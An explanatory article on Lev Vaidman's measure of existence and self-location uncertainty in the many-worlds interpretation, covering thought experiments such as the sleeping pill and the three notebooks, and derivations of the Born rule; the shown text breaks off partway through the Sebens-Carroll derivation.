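# Vaidman's measure of existence and self-location uncertainty in the many-worlds interpretation

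## What is a world's measure of existence?

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own world, and all the worlds coexist in a single universe. The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed the interpretation in 1957. Its most persistent difficulty is explaining probability. Physicists test quantum mechanics by comparing how often outcomes occur with their calculated probabilities, but it is not obvious what a probability could be if every outcome happens. Since the 1990s, Lev Vaidman, a physicist at Tel Aviv University, has been developing an answer centred on a quantity he calls a world's measure of existence.

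### From one neutron to many worlds

Quantum mechanics assigns every physical system a quantum state, a mathematical object from which physicists calculate what they can predict about the system. Vaidman, in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, a paper he circulated as a preprint in 1996 and published in 1998, starts from a simple case. A neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, meets a beam splitter, which can either let it through or deflect it. Detector D1 stands on one of the two paths beyond the splitter and detector D2 on the other. Once past the splitter, the neutron has the state

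α |towards D1⟩ + β |towards D2⟩.

Such a sum is called a superposition, and α and β are its amplitudes. They are complex numbers, so each has a magnitude and a phase, like the length and direction of an arrow. The Born rule gives the probability of finding the neutron in D1 as |α|² and in D2 as |β|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. For a "10%-90%" splitter, |α|² is 0.1 and |β|² is 0.9.

Interference experiments are evidence against the idea that the neutron takes just one path and the superposition reflects our ignorance of which. Suppose experimenters use mirrors to bring the two paths back together at another splitter, with both splitters dividing evenly. If each neutron had taken a single path, half of them should end up in each detector. In a suitably tuned apparatus, they all reach D1. This is because the two paths contribute ½ and ½ to the amplitude for D1, which add up to 1,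 but +½ and −½ to the amplitude for D2, which cancel. Probabilities can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

The Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change over time, contains nothing that restricts it to small things such as neutrons. If it also applies to the detectors and the experimenter, the superposition spreads to them. The total state then has a term with amplitude α in which D1 has fired and the experimenter sees that it has, and a term with amplitude β in which D2 has fired and the experimenter sees that it has. But experimenters only ever report one click. The usual solution is to postulate that measurement causes a collapse, in which all the terms but one vanish, and that the Born rule gives each term's probability of being the one that remains. Vaidman objects that collapse would be the only random process in fundamental physics and the only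 one that acts at a distance, and that nobody can say exactly when it occurs.

Everett proposed leaving out collapse, so both terms remain. One contains an experimenter who sees only D1 fire, and the other contains one who sees only D2 fire. Each finds that her colleagues agree with her, because they have split in the same way. Vaidman calls each such term a world. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026), defines a world as the totality of macroscopic objects in a definite, classically described state, so a cat in a world is either alive or dead, never in a superposition of the two.

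David Wallace's *Everettian Rationality* (2003) distinguishes two problems with probability. The incoherence problem is how probability can make sense when every outcome occurs. The quantitative problem is why the probabilities, if there are any, should equal squared amplitudes. The quantitative problem is hardly noticeable when the amplitudes are equal, as Hilary Greaves remarks in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* (2004), but critics have thought the unequal cases fatal. A 10%-90% splitter produces a D1 outcome and a D2 outcome, both actual, yet experimenters who repeat the run find D2 about nine times in ten. Vaidman answers the incoherence problem by considering an observer who has already branched but has not yet looked at the result. For the quantitative problem, he adds a postulate that ties her probabilities to the measure of existence.

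### The definition

The universe as a whole also has a quantum state, and Vaidman writes it as a sum over worlds:

|Universe⟩ = Σ αᵢ |world i⟩.

Each world comes with an amplitude αᵢ. Its measure of existence is the squared magnitude of that amplitude:

μᵢ = |αᵢ|².

Distinct worlds correspond to orthogonal states, which means states with no overlap, and the measures of all the worlds therefore add up to 1. An equivalent formula is

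μᵢ = ⟨Universe| Pᵢ |Universe⟩,

where Pᵢ is a projection operator. It keeps the part of the universal state that fits the description of world i and removes the rest. Applied to the sum above, it leaves αᵢ |world i⟩, and the overlap of that remainder with the full state is |αᵢ|² once more. With this formula one can begin from a description (this pointer here, that cat alive) and calculate how much of the universal state answers to it. If the result is zero, then by Vaidman's definition there is no such world.

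When a world splits, its measure is divided among the resulting worlds. If a world of measure μ contains a neutron about to enter the beam splitter, the worlds that follow have measures μ|α|² and μ|β|², which add up to μ. Ten even splits in a row produce 1,024 worlds, each with 1/1,024 of the original measure. Nobody knows the universal state, so nobody can work out the measure of her own world. But Vaidman's uses of the measure require only ratios, and an experimenter who has just seen the result of a quantum experiment knows the ratio between her measure and that of her twin, the person with the same past who saw the other result.

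A person also has a measure, the sum of the measures of all the worlds that contain her. It need not shrink when a world splits. In *All is Ψ*, Vaidman (2016) considers the time after someone far away has made a measurement but before any trace of the result has arrived here. The world has already split, but a person here is still undivided and belongs to both new worlds.

### Mathematics and the bridge to experience

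Vaidman divides the many-worlds interpretation into a mathematical part and a part that connects the mathematics with experience. The mathematical part contains only the quantum state of the universe and the Schrödinger equation. Worlds belong to the part about experience, because nothing in the equation marks where one world ends and the next begins. People draw these divisions using ordinary concepts, which are vague. These concepts don't settle, for example, whether a mouse that a cat has just swallowed is part of the cat, or how far the cat must move before it counts as being somewhere else. Vaidman thinks such vagueness would be intolerable in a law of physics but is harmless in an account of what people experience.

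The measure of existence belongs with the worlds, because although it is computed from the universal state, its value depends on which terms one treats as worlds. This has a practical advantage for Vaidman, since he can add a postulate about probability that refers to the measure without changing the physics. In *The many-worlds view of quantum mechanics*, Vaidman (2025) draws the contrast in philosophical terms, saying that the mathematical part is about what exists and the bridge is about what sentient beings experience and know.

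Vaidman (2014), in *Quantum Theory and Determinism*, concedes that the name "measure of existence" suggests ontology, meaning an account of what exists. On his view, worlds and people are not part of the ontology but patterns in the wave function, and he considers separate terms for "physical reality" and the "reality of experience". *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) takes the name more literally. It keeps Vaidman's formula but departs from his view of its status by treating the measure as a physical property of the wave function, and it uses the measure in a principle of indifference between branches that occupy the same "amount of reality".

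People do not feel their own measure of existence. A person with a tiny measure sees the same brightness and feels the same weight as she would with a large one, because the Schrödinger equation is linear. Multiplying a state by a constant multiplies the later state by the same constant and changes nothing else about how it evolves. Vaidman illustrates this with the neutron inside the interferometer. In some sense there is only half a neutron on each path, yet any measurement made on that path alone would find the full mass and spin.

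The measure is also not a count of worlds. At the 10%-90% splitter there is one kind of result for each detector, whatever the amplitudes, and Wallace observes in *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007) that the number of branches is unrelated to their weight, his word for the squared amplitude. Vaidman doubts that worlds have a definite number, because the concept of a world is loosely defined. To illustrate the difference between number and measure, he imagines aliens who copy the Earth overnight, so that three identical planets orbit the Sun in the morning. All three exist equally, each with measure 1. Vaidman notes in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?* (2022) that quantum worlds differ from classical ones because their measures can lie between zero and one.

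Vaidman denies that a world of small measure is less real. He allows that there is "more" of one world than of another, but an experimenter who hears that the neutron went to D1 should not think her world more real than the one where it went to D2, and readers have no reason to suppose that their own world has the largest measure. He has not kept to this view quite strictly. When he discusses the faint outer tails of a large object's wave, he finds it natural to disregard branches of very small amplitude, which he describes as having very small "existence". That may be only a convenience of calculation, but it is an odd phrase given his view that a small measure does not make a world less real.

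### A bet with a being that can make worlds interfere

Vaidman uses interference to explain why a person's present measure of existence matters, and not only how it will divide in the next experiment, even though nobody can feel it. Suppose a neutron on the upper path of the interferometer could form expectations but knew nothing of the lower path. It would expect even odds at the last splitter, yet the experimenter, who controls both paths, can send it to D1 every time. Vaidman imagines a being with the technology to make whole worlds interfere, whose relation to us is like ours to the neutron.

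The being offers to bet an experimenter, at even odds, that a neutron sent through a 10%-90% splitter will end up in D1. It also promises not to touch her neutron. By the Born rule she should welcome the bet, since the neutron has a 90% chance of ending up in D2. But she remembers getting a very improbable result in another quantum experiment a little earlier. A twin in another world got the probable result, and that world has a far larger measure. The being can change the twin's world, including the twin's memories, until it matches hers except that the neutron reaches the splitter from the other side. The two worlds then interfere, and D2 may never fire. Vaidman concludes that she should refuse the bet if her measure is small compared with that of any twin the being can reach, and accept it if hers is large.

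He does not work out how small is too small, but the figure follows from his set-up. Call her amplitude a and the twin's b, and take all the amplitudes to be real and positive for simplicity. Her neutron leaves the splitter as α |D1⟩ + β |D2⟩. Quantum evolution is unitary, which means that it preserves total measure and keeps orthogonal states orthogonal, and so a neutron entering from the other side must leave as β |D1⟩ − α |D2⟩. The combined amplitude for D2 is

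aβ − bα,

which vanishes when b/a = β/α. Squaring gives a ratio of measures of 0.9 to 0.1. To abolish the 90% outcome, then, the being needs a twin world with at least nine times her measure (if it has more, the being can use just a part of it). For a 50%-50% splitter a twin of equal measure is enough.

Her even-money bet becomes unfavorable well before that point. By the same formula, a twin of equal measure reduces D2's share of the combined measure from 90% to 20%. A twin with only a quarter of her measure reduces it to 50%, at which she no longer has an advantage.

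Vaidman retold the story in 2014 with an alien in place of the being. He advised the observer to refuse any bet if her measure is smaller than that of the parallel world, because the alien could then arrange any outcome with certainty. That threshold is right for a splitter that divides evenly, but for an uneven one it depends on the odds.

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replaces the bet with a variant of Wigner's friend, a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. In the original, a friend makes a measurement while Wigner treats the friend as another quantum system. Here Vaidman is the friend, and Wigner can make people undergo quantum interference. An experiment produces two successors, Lev A and Lev B, and Lev A's world has half the measure of Lev B's. Both plan a further experiment that splits evenly into results C and D. Wigner can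 ensure that Lev A has no future containing C, but he cannot do the same to Lev B. This agrees with the calculation for an even splitter, which requires a twin of at least equal measure. Lev A's twin has twice his measure, but Lev B's twin has only half of his. The difference has little practical effect, though, because Wigner could use the whole of Lev A's world to reduce the share of C in Lev B's future from 50% to about 3%.

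No one could do any of this with foreseeable technology, and without such a being the measure of one's present world makes no difference to what one should do. Even with the being, only the ratio of that measure to the measure of a twin it can reach matters. Still, the thought experiment shows that the measure is more than a label for betting odds. It also makes Vaidman's division of the theory somewhat harder to maintain, because what the being can cancel depends on amplitudes and unitarity, which are both on the mathematical side, and only the decision to call the interfering terms "worlds" comes from us.

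The quantity is older than Vaidman's name for it. He cites the probability measure in Everett's 1957 paper and a diagram in the philosopher Michael Lockwood's *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989). In the original 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he wrote that the measure of existence makes Everett's measure precise; in the 2026 revision he wrote only that it "directly parallels" Everett's measure. In the 1990s, Vaidman claimed as new the thought experiment in which a person should act differently because of the measure of her present world, and an account of how an observer can be ignorant of an outcome after every outcome has occurred.

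## How can an observer be uncertain if every outcome happens?

Suppose an experimenter is about to make a quantum measurement with outcomes A and B. The world with A will have one third of her present world's measure, and the world with B two thirds. In a collapse theory, she has a 1/3 probability of seeing A. In the many-worlds interpretation, one of her successors will see A and another will see B, and she can know this beforehand. Determinism alone doesn't rule out probability, since a gambler can bet sensibly on a deterministic roulette wheel when he doesn't know exactly how the croupier spun it. But the experimenter may know every relevant physical detail. Vaidman concludes that it makes no sense for her to ask whether she will get A or B, because she will correspond to both successors, so he looks for ignorance after the split instead.

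### The sleeping pill

In Vaidman's first version of the thought experiment, a neutron that dislikes beam splitters sleeps until it reaches a detector. The later version has a human subject. The experimenter takes a sleeping pill before the measurement. While she sleeps, the apparatus records its result, and assistants carry her to room A if the result is A and to room B if it is B. The rooms are identical inside. She wakes, and before she opens her eyes someone asks her which room she is in. The state is now

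√(1/3) |result A⟩ |she is in room A⟩ + √(2/3) |result B⟩ |she is in room B⟩.

Two women hear the question. Each is in a particular room and could find out which by opening her eyes, so for each of them the question has a correct answer that she does not know. More physics would not help her, because the formula above describes both women and does not specify which one she is.

Nobody looking at both rooms from outside can be ignorant in this way. An outsider has to identify a woman by her location, and the probability that the woman in room A is in room A is trivially 1. Vaidman pointed out in 1996 that the sleeper doesn't need this information to identify herself, because she can just say "I". A colleague in one of the two worlds may also be ignorant of the result, but then he is uncertain about his own location.

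The outsider's knowledge also affects how the sleeper should bet. In *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2025), Vaidman makes this point with two copies of Captain Kirk who have their eyes closed and wear different colors, and it also applies to the rooms. If a visitor who can see the room offers her a bet on room A, she should refuse, because he would offer it only in room B. Her bets reflect her credence only if she chooses which room to bet on and the visitor does not know her choice.

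The two women have the same memories and the same evidence, so they should give the same answer. By Vaidman's rule, both have a credence of 1/3 in being in room A, including the one who is in room B. Because they agree, Vaidman can define the experimenter's probability of A before the measurement as the credence in A that her successors will share. It does not make her uncertain, and she still expects both results.

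### One rule for credence and another for action

Before opening her eyes, the sleeper can have a credence about which room she is in, but her ignorance doesn't determine what it should be. She would be just as ignorant if she gave each room 1/2. Vaidman therefore adds the Probability Postulate, under which an observer should set her credence in an outcome in proportion to the total measure of existence of all the worlds with that outcome. In the 1996 wording, if a world of measure μ splits, the probability of finding oneself in a resulting world of measure μᵢ is μᵢ/μ. The philosopher Paul Tappenden named this the "Born-Vaidman rule". In *Identity and uncertainty in Everett's multiverse*, Tappenden (2008) remarks that it seems to be at least as well grounded as a postulate as the Born rule is in collapse theories.

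Vaidman's second rule, the Behavior Principle, is that we care about our successor worlds in proportion to their measures of existence. It applies to the experimenter who has not yet taken the pill and is not ignorant of anything.

A simple bet shows how the two rules fit together. A ticket pays one dollar in the world with result A. A sleeper who has woken but not looked should pay up to a third of a dollar for it, because her credence in A is 1/3. Suppose instead that the experimenter buys it before the measurement at a price p. One successor gains 1 − p and the other loses p, and if she weights them by measure, she breaks even when

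(1/3)(1 − p) − (2/3)p = 0,

which gives p = 1/3. The price is the same, but the sleeper arrives at it through ignorance and the experimenter through concern for two people who will both exist.

### Three notebooks

In 1996, Vaidman thought the pill was hardly necessary, because in a typical experiment the apparatus is already in a superposition before anyone knows the result. But *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability* (McQueen and Vaidman, 2018) argues that the observer must have split as well. It describes a professor who asks a student to measure a particle's spin, write the result (↑ or ↓) in a notebook and leave the closed notebook on the professor's desk. The measures are again 1/3 for ↑ and 2/3 for ↓.

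In the first case, the student lays the notebook parallel to the edge of the desk whatever the result. When the professor comes in and sees it, the state may be

[√(1/3) |↑⟩ |parallel, "↑" inside⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩ |parallel, "↓" inside⟩] |professor sees parallel⟩.

There are two worlds, because the ink marks differ, but the professor's state is the same in both. She is one person who belongs to both worlds, so she cannot sensibly ask which of them she is in. McQueen and Vaidman call this absent self-location uncertainty. For this reason, they reject a well-known derivation of the Born rule by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll.

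In the second case, the student rotates the notebook if the result is ↓:

√(1/3) |↑⟩ |parallel, "↑" inside⟩ |professor sees parallel⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩ |rotated, "↓" inside⟩ |professor sees rotated⟩.

There are now two professors, and each can see the angle of her notebook, but neither knows which result it indicates. Their uncertainty depends on ignorance of a physical fact, so it is not purely about self-location. Anyone who knew the full quantum state could work out the result from the angle.

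For clean uncertainty, the student always places the notebook in the same way but gently rotates the whole building if the result is ↓:

√(1/3) |↑⟩ |parallel, "↑" inside⟩ |professor sees parallel⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩ |rotated, "↓" inside⟩ |rotated professor sees parallel⟩.

The two professors have different orientations in space, but everything looks the same to them. Even if they knew the complete quantum state, neither could tell which one she is. The sleeping-pill experiment involves the same kind of uncertainty.

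McQueen and Vaidman hold that both tainted and clean uncertainty can support probability. The tainted case needs a qualification. If the professor has no idea which angle goes with which result, the Probability Postulate gives her a credence of 1/3 in ↑. But suppose she is 80% sure that this student leaves the notebook parallel for ↑. Seeing it parallel should then raise her credence in ↑ to

(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

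The calculation still uses measures of existence, but it also uses her beliefs about the student. Her situation resembles what Adlam calls superficially self-locating uncertainty in *Against Self-Location* (2024), such as waking up without knowing the time.

Vaidman's 2025 paper is stricter about what counts as two observers. Even if many molecules in Kirk's brain are entangled with the color of his outfit, Vaidman counts one Kirk as long as the entanglement has not reached the parts that underlie his present awareness. Two copies with the same awareness must be in different places to count as two observers. Two referees asked why position is special, and one imagined that mosquitoes on the planet are attracted to blue, so only the Kirk in blue hears buzzing. Vaidman replied that this is tainted uncertainty, because a Kirk who knew about the mosquitoes would know his color. He thinks position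 matters because physical interactions are local, so a person can find out where she is by looking around and consulting a map.

### Does the uncertainty come too late?

People choose experiments and place bets before the measurement, when Vaidman's observer is not yet uncertain. The philosopher David Albert objects that the successors' uncertainty "comes too late in the game". Peter Lewis, in *Uncertainty and probability for branching selves* (2007), similarly objects that uncertainty about what has happened cannot guide a decision about what to do.

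McQueen and Vaidman answer that Albert is wrong to expect the later uncertainty to imply an earlier one. The experimenter is certain of what will happen, but her successors will receive the winnings. Before they open their eyes, they will want her to have bet in line with their credences, so it is rational for her to bet that way. McQueen and Vaidman add that she may also care more about successors with a greater measure of existence.

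Uncertainty about the result and care for one's successors are two different reasons for valuing the ticket. If every successor sees the result at once, nobody is ever uncertain, yet the ticket is still worth a third of a dollar under the Behavior Principle. Greaves defends an account of this type, which does not involve uncertainty. If the experimenter does not care about her successors at all, their credences give her no reason to do anything. So the decision depends on caring, and Lewis is right that uncertainty alone cannot guide it.

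Uncertainty can still help to justify the weights. Concern for two people who will both exist does not explain why one should count twice as much as the other. But if both wake with their eyes closed and accept the Probability Postulate, each would pay up to a third of a dollar for the ticket. Since they agree, an experimenter who wants to follow their wishes doesn't have to weigh one against the other.

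In an ordinary experiment, however, the observer's successors never have this moment of agreement. Tappenden argues that its possibility is enough to justify a bet made beforehand. His experimenter, Hydra, measures a spin for which UP and DOWN have equal measures. A bet pays three to one on UP, and she must place her stake before the measurement. If her successors were blindfolded afterwards, both would think the bet a good one and would regret it if she had turned it down, so she should take it. If she knows there will be no blindfolds, the successor who sees DOWN will still be sorry to have lost, but she can't reasonably regret accepting a bet that she would have thought good while blindfolded. Tappenden (2019), in *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction*, points out that the same reasoning works in a theory with real chances, where avoiding possible regret is as good a reason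 to bet as pursuing possible gain.

The step from actual to hypothetical blindfolds is the weakest part of this argument. A losing gambler can excuse the bet because she was ignorant when she made it, but Hydra was never ignorant. It is not obvious why a judgment that nobody makes should outweigh the complaint of a successor who has lost money.

Lewis also questions using Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle to carry the credence back in time more directly. The principle says, roughly, that if you expect to have a certain credence later, you should have it now. The experimenter expects to wake with a credence of 1/3 in being in the A world, but before the split there is no such uncertainty for her to have. *Probability, Self-Location and Quantum Branching* (Lewis 2008; journal version 2009) argues that self-location probabilities typically violate Reflection and that decision-theoretic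 arguments for the Born rule presuppose it. Tappenden says his argument does not assume the principle.

### Is there enough to be uncertain about?

Wallace raises the more practical objection that in most tests of quantum mechanics, the observer sees the result too soon after the measurement to be uncertain about it. He finds Vaidman's probabilities "somewhat contrived" as a foundation for how we learn about quantum mechanics. Still, he considers Vaidman's strategy the only promising way to rescue the view that an observer becomes several people.

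McQueen and Vaidman reply that self-location uncertainty is everywhere. A physicist who has read how colleagues set up an experiment, but not their results, is usually in a tainted state and can calculate the probability of being in a world with particular results. This answers the objection about time, but it relies on a kind of uncertainty that Vaidman calls trivial in his 2025 paper. He concedes there that most experiments have no stage at which observers have split but don't yet know the outcome, so the postulate does not formally yield the Born rule for them. He extends the postulate to these experiments by arguing that blindfolding an observer could hardly change the statistics of her results, especially since such an effect could allow faster-than-light signals.

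Lewis's 2009 paper raises a deeper objection. He agrees with Vaidman that if probability applies to measurement outcomes at all, it must measure self-location uncertainty, but he argues that branching lacks the structure such probabilities need. The notebook cases provide part of a reply. In the clean case there are two professors in different physical states, so each has something definite to be ignorant about. But this does not settle how she should divide her credence. If Vaidman is right that the number of worlds is not well defined, she cannot settle it by counting them, and the measure of existence gives her an answer only because the Probability Postulate requires her to use it.

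Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, argues that no one could be in the sleeper's position. On Gao's account, an observer is in one branch only if her physical state encodes the outcome, and she is uncertain only if her beliefs do not reflect it. Gao then divides her into a memory that holds the record and a decision-making part that cannot access it. The memory has no beliefs, so it cannot be uncertain. The decision-making part is the same in every branch, so it has no branch of its own to be uncertain about. If the two parts share information, the uncertainty disappears, and if they don't, Gao denies that they form a single agent.

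This argument works better against the first notebook case than against the sleeping pill. Gao describes the pill as blocking access to a memory of the outcome, but Vaidman's sleeper never had such a memory. She differs from her twin in the position of her whole body. Gao's own definition places an observer in a branch if her state is "appropriately correlated" with the outcome, and the sleeper's position meets that condition. Gao answers that the room then serves as the memory, and that the sleeper and room together "know" the result. But a person carrying a sealed letter does not know its contents, even though she and the letter together contain the information.

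### Uncertainty before the measurement

Other philosophers have tried to make the observer uncertain when she decides. In 1988, Albert and Barry Loewer proposed that every sentient being has a continuous infinity of minds. When the experimenter's brain enters a superposition of seeing A and seeing B, each mind goes at random to one perception or the other, with the quantum probabilities. "I" refers to a single mind, so she can ask before the measurement what she will see, and the answer is a matter of real chance. Vaidman objects that this proposal adds something to the quantum state and introduces a random process of the kind that many-worlds theorists wanted to avoid.

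Simon Saunders and Alastair Wilson instead developed a picture in which worlds diverge. Two worlds that will differ tomorrow are already separate today, though exactly alike, and the experimenter lives in only one of them. She may therefore not know whether hers is an A world or a B world, even though nothing is random. Vaidman finds nothing in the standard formalism that corresponds to the separate worlds. Wilson maintains that the mathematics is compatible with both separate histories and a shared one. Saunders has since pursued an account of probability without diverging worlds.

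Saunders and Wallace also tried to get the same uncertainty while keeping a shared past. They treat a person as a whole history extended through time, so two people can coincide before the measurement, like two roads that share a stretch. Tappenden (2007), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, objects that when the shared body says "I", nothing makes the word refer to one person rather than the other. Saunders and Wallace reply that we should interpret the utterance charitably, as two people each saying something true. Zhonghao Lu, in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, sets aside the dispute about language and asks what fact the observer could be ignorant of. Lu argues that if one physical state underlies two minds with different futures, then either something about those minds is not physical or the quantum state leaves something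 out. Lu makes the same argument against diverging worlds.

Vaidman's 2025 paper argues for self-location by a similar process of elimination. If the quantum state is all there is, an observer who has not yet become entangled with the result will evolve into a set of observers, and there is no fact about which of them she will become. A driver approaching a fork can be uncertain which road she will take, but this observer is like a photon that goes both ways at a beam splitter, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. Many minds, or the particle positions that David Bohm added to quantum mechanics, would supply the missing fact, but both add to the theory. Uncertainty is therefore possible only after the observer has split and before she knows the result. Vaidman concludes that self-location is necessary for understanding probability in the many-worlds interpretation, and his encyclopedia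 entry describes the 2025 paper as arguing that it is the only solution. The argument is strong for someone who accepts both that the quantum state is complete and that probability requires ignorance, but Greaves does not accept the second assumption.

Albert finds the result outrageous. He says that on such an account, experiments can confirm a theory of these probabilities only "for me", as a claim about the world centered on myself, and that science should aim for more. Vaidman agrees that the change is radical, since the law governing the quantum state now needs a second law about what observers should expect. But he replies that observers in each world have the same evidence as observers in a single world with the corresponding collapses. He would rather accept this extra law than randomness and action at a distance.

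## Why should the probabilities be squared amplitudes?

Vaidman has changed his mind about how far one can justify the Probability Postulate. In his 1998 paper on the neutron, he held that having many worlds does not help to derive the rule. In 2012, he offered a derivation from symmetry and relativistic causality, the principle that no action can affect a distant place faster than light could reach it. He and McQueen later expanded it into a full proof. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the proof is only as strong as the principles it adds to the many-worlds interpretation.

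### Splitting unequal worlds into equal ones

The simplest argument divides worlds of unequal measure into worlds of equal measure. Suppose again that the world with result A has measure 1/3 and the world with result B has measure 2/3. While the sleeper's eyes are still closed, assistants in the B world make an unrelated measurement that splits it evenly. There are now three worlds of measure 1/3. If worlds of equal measure deserve equal credence, each gets 1/3, and since two of them contain B, her credence in B should be 2/3. For other ratios, finer splitting can bring the worlds' measures arbitrarily close to equal.

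Besides the premise about equal measures, this argument needs additivity, which means that the credence in being in a world must equal the sum of the credences in the worlds into which it splits. Without additivity, we could not infer the right credences before the extra measurement from those after it. Additivity by itself excludes branch counting, which gives B a credence of 1/2 before the extra measurement and 2/3 afterwards, so anyone attracted to branch counting will want a reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends additivity on the grounds that the experimenters should not care how the extra measurement turns out, because its only purpose is to split worlds. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) examines five other derivations and finds that all of them require additivity.

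Vaidman (2020), in *Derivations of the Born Rule*, describes an apparatus that does the splitting itself when it measures the spin of an atom in the state √0.4 |up⟩ + √0.6 |down⟩. Two single-atom detectors cover the area where "up" atoms arrive, and three cover the area where "down" atoms arrive. The final state has five terms of equal amplitude, one for each detector that could fire, so if these are equally probable, "up" has a probability of 2/5. Vaidman argues that no other division of the five detectors would make the amplitudes equal, so the numbers were not chosen just to get the right answer. He still considers this more an explanation of the Born rule than a derivation, because it assumes that equal amplitudes mean equal probabilities.

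Most attempts to justify that assumption appeal to symmetry. David Deutsch and Wallace argue from the preferences of a rational bettor. Wojciech Zurek uses the fact that one can undo a swap of a system's states by swapping the states of whatever the system is entangled with. McQueen and Vaidman use the symmetry of physical space.

### Alex's two rooms

In McQueen and Vaidman's proof, a particle is spread equally over three distant places, A, B and C, evenly spaced around a circle:

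√(1/3) (|a⟩ + |b⟩ + |c⟩).

Each place has an identical detector and a sleeping observer: Alex at A, Bob at B and Charlie at C. Each man starts in a "ready" room. If his detector finds the particle, assistants carry him to a "found" room that looks the same inside. Exactly one man moves in each world. Alex wakes and wonders which room he is in. McQueen and Vaidman reason that there are three exclusive possibilities, that their probabilities add up to 1 and that the situation is the same for all three men. Alex should therefore have a credence of 1/3 that he is in his found room.

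Symmetry alone does not quite yield this number. Suppose each man had a credence of 1/2 that he himself had moved and 1/4 for each of the others. That also treats the men alike, and it has some appeal because there are just two Alexes, one in each room. (By McQueen and Vaidman's own account of the closed notebook, the Alex in the ready room belongs both to the world where Bob moved and to the one where Charlie did.) The proof also needs the three men to agree on the probability of each outcome, and there is good reason to require this. Exactly one man moves in each run, so the three men cannot each move half the time in any world, and their expectations could not all be right.

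The next step removes the symmetry. Instead of meeting detectors at B and C, the two waves meet at a beam splitter, which merges them into one wave that travels to D. A fourth observer, Daniel, sleeps there under the same arrangement. The particle's state is now

√(1/3) |a⟩ + √(2/3) |d⟩.

Nothing has changed at A. Physicists describe one part of a larger system by its reduced density matrix, which contains everything needed to predict measurements on that part alone. After the measurement, the one for A is

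⅓ |found⟩⟨found| + ⅔ |ready⟩⟨ready|,

where "found" and "ready" each describe Alex and his detector together. It is the same whether the other waves reach B and C or merge at D. McQueen and Vaidman now invoke local supervenience, the principle that what happens in a region depends only on the quantum description of that region and its immediate vicinity. Alex's credence must therefore remain 1/3. Branch counting would raise it to 1/2, because there are now two worlds instead of three.

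The same reasoning with N places on the circle shows that an amplitude of 1/√N at A gives a credence of 1/N, whatever happens to the wave elsewhere. If the amplitude at A is √(M/N) and the rest of the wave consists of N − M separate pieces with amplitude 1/√N, each piece has probability 1/N, which leaves M/N for A. By local supervenience, the probability at A stays the same however the other pieces are rearranged. Continuity extends the rule to irrational values of the squared amplitude. The rule also covers spin measurements, because an experimenter can transfer a spin state to a particle's position before measuring it.

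A parallel proof works for collapse theories. In these theories, a measurement at B can instantly change the state at A, so local supervenience fails. McQueen and Vaidman instead assume that nobody can send signals faster than light. If merging the waves raised the probability at A from 1/3 to 1/2, people at B and C could send a message to A by choosing whether to merge the waves of many particles. With 900 particles, the observer at A would find about 300 if the waves were left separate and 450 if they were merged, and random variation of about 15 would not hide the difference.

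### Can locality fix a credence?

Local supervenience is plausible for physical events, but the proof applies it to what Alex ought to believe. There is one Alex in each room whatever credence he adopts. McQueen and Vaidman recognize this gap and reply that probability assignments are physically testable, because Alex can repeat the experiment and compare the frequencies with his credence. But after many repetitions, region A contains Alexes with every possible record. Locality guarantees that nobody far away can alter this collection or the weights of its members, but it does not determine which of them Alex should expect to be.

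Vaidman concedes the point in his 2020 paper with an example. Alice and Bob share a particle that is equally at her site and his. Suppose branch counting, which Vaidman calls the "Equal rule", were the true rule for self-location. If Bob does nothing, Alice's measurement creates two worlds, and she has a probability of 1/2 of being in the one where she finds the particle. If Bob first splits his part of the wave into 100 pieces and measures which one contains the particle, there are 101 worlds, and her probability drops to 1/101. With enough particles, Bob could send her messages faster than light. Yet the quantum state would evolve just as it does now. A being that could observe all the worlds together would find no faster-than-light effect, since the signals would exist only for observers inside the worlds.

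Unitary evolution therefore does not exclude branch counting, and Vaidman concludes that the many-worlds interpretation needs a separate postulate about experience. One option is to require that relativistic causality also hold for what observers find within their worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists others. Short (2023) uses three axioms: probabilities depend only on the present state, are zero for worlds of zero amplitude, and cannot flow between worlds that do not interact. Saunders (2026) argues that a single axiom is enough, namely that an action in one world cannot change the probability of an event in a parallel one.

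McQueen and Vaidman's proof shows that anyone who wants credences to respect symmetry and locality must set them equal to squared amplitudes. This is a problem for branch counting, whose advocate must accept that strangers far away can change what she should expect to see. Their other argument against branch counting is weaker. They compare it to giving every American state the same credence after being dropped, blindfolded, at a random point in the country. Larger states should get more credence in that case because a random point is more likely to fall in them, but no comparable process places observers in worlds.

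In 2022, Vaidman rejected as false the claim that many-worlds theorists can derive the Born rule instead of postulating it, although he mentioned his own proof in the same article. He is consistent if the proof only supports the postulate. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* interprets him as saying that postulating the measure is simpler than deriving it from constraints on rational belief.

### Two displays

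*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2015) starts with a principle about credences, which avoids the step from physics to credence. This Epistemic Separability Principle says that your credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of the environment. In the quantum case, Alice's credence about what a detector shows may depend only on the reduced density matrix of Alice and that detector.

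They motivate the principle with an example. Alice has not yet looked at the result of a spin measurement with equal amplitudes for up and down. Elsewhere, Bob's device measures a second particle, but only if her result was up. This splits the up branch in two, so branch counting would lower her credence in down from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing about her or her detector has changed.

For the derivation, Alice's apparatus has two displays. The first shows ↑ or ↓. The second shows ♥ for up and ♦ for down, but someone could have wired it the other way round. Write P₁ for her credences under the original wiring and P₂ for those under the reversed wiring. Then

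P₁(↑) = P₁(♥) = P₂(♥) = P₂(↓) = P₁(↓).

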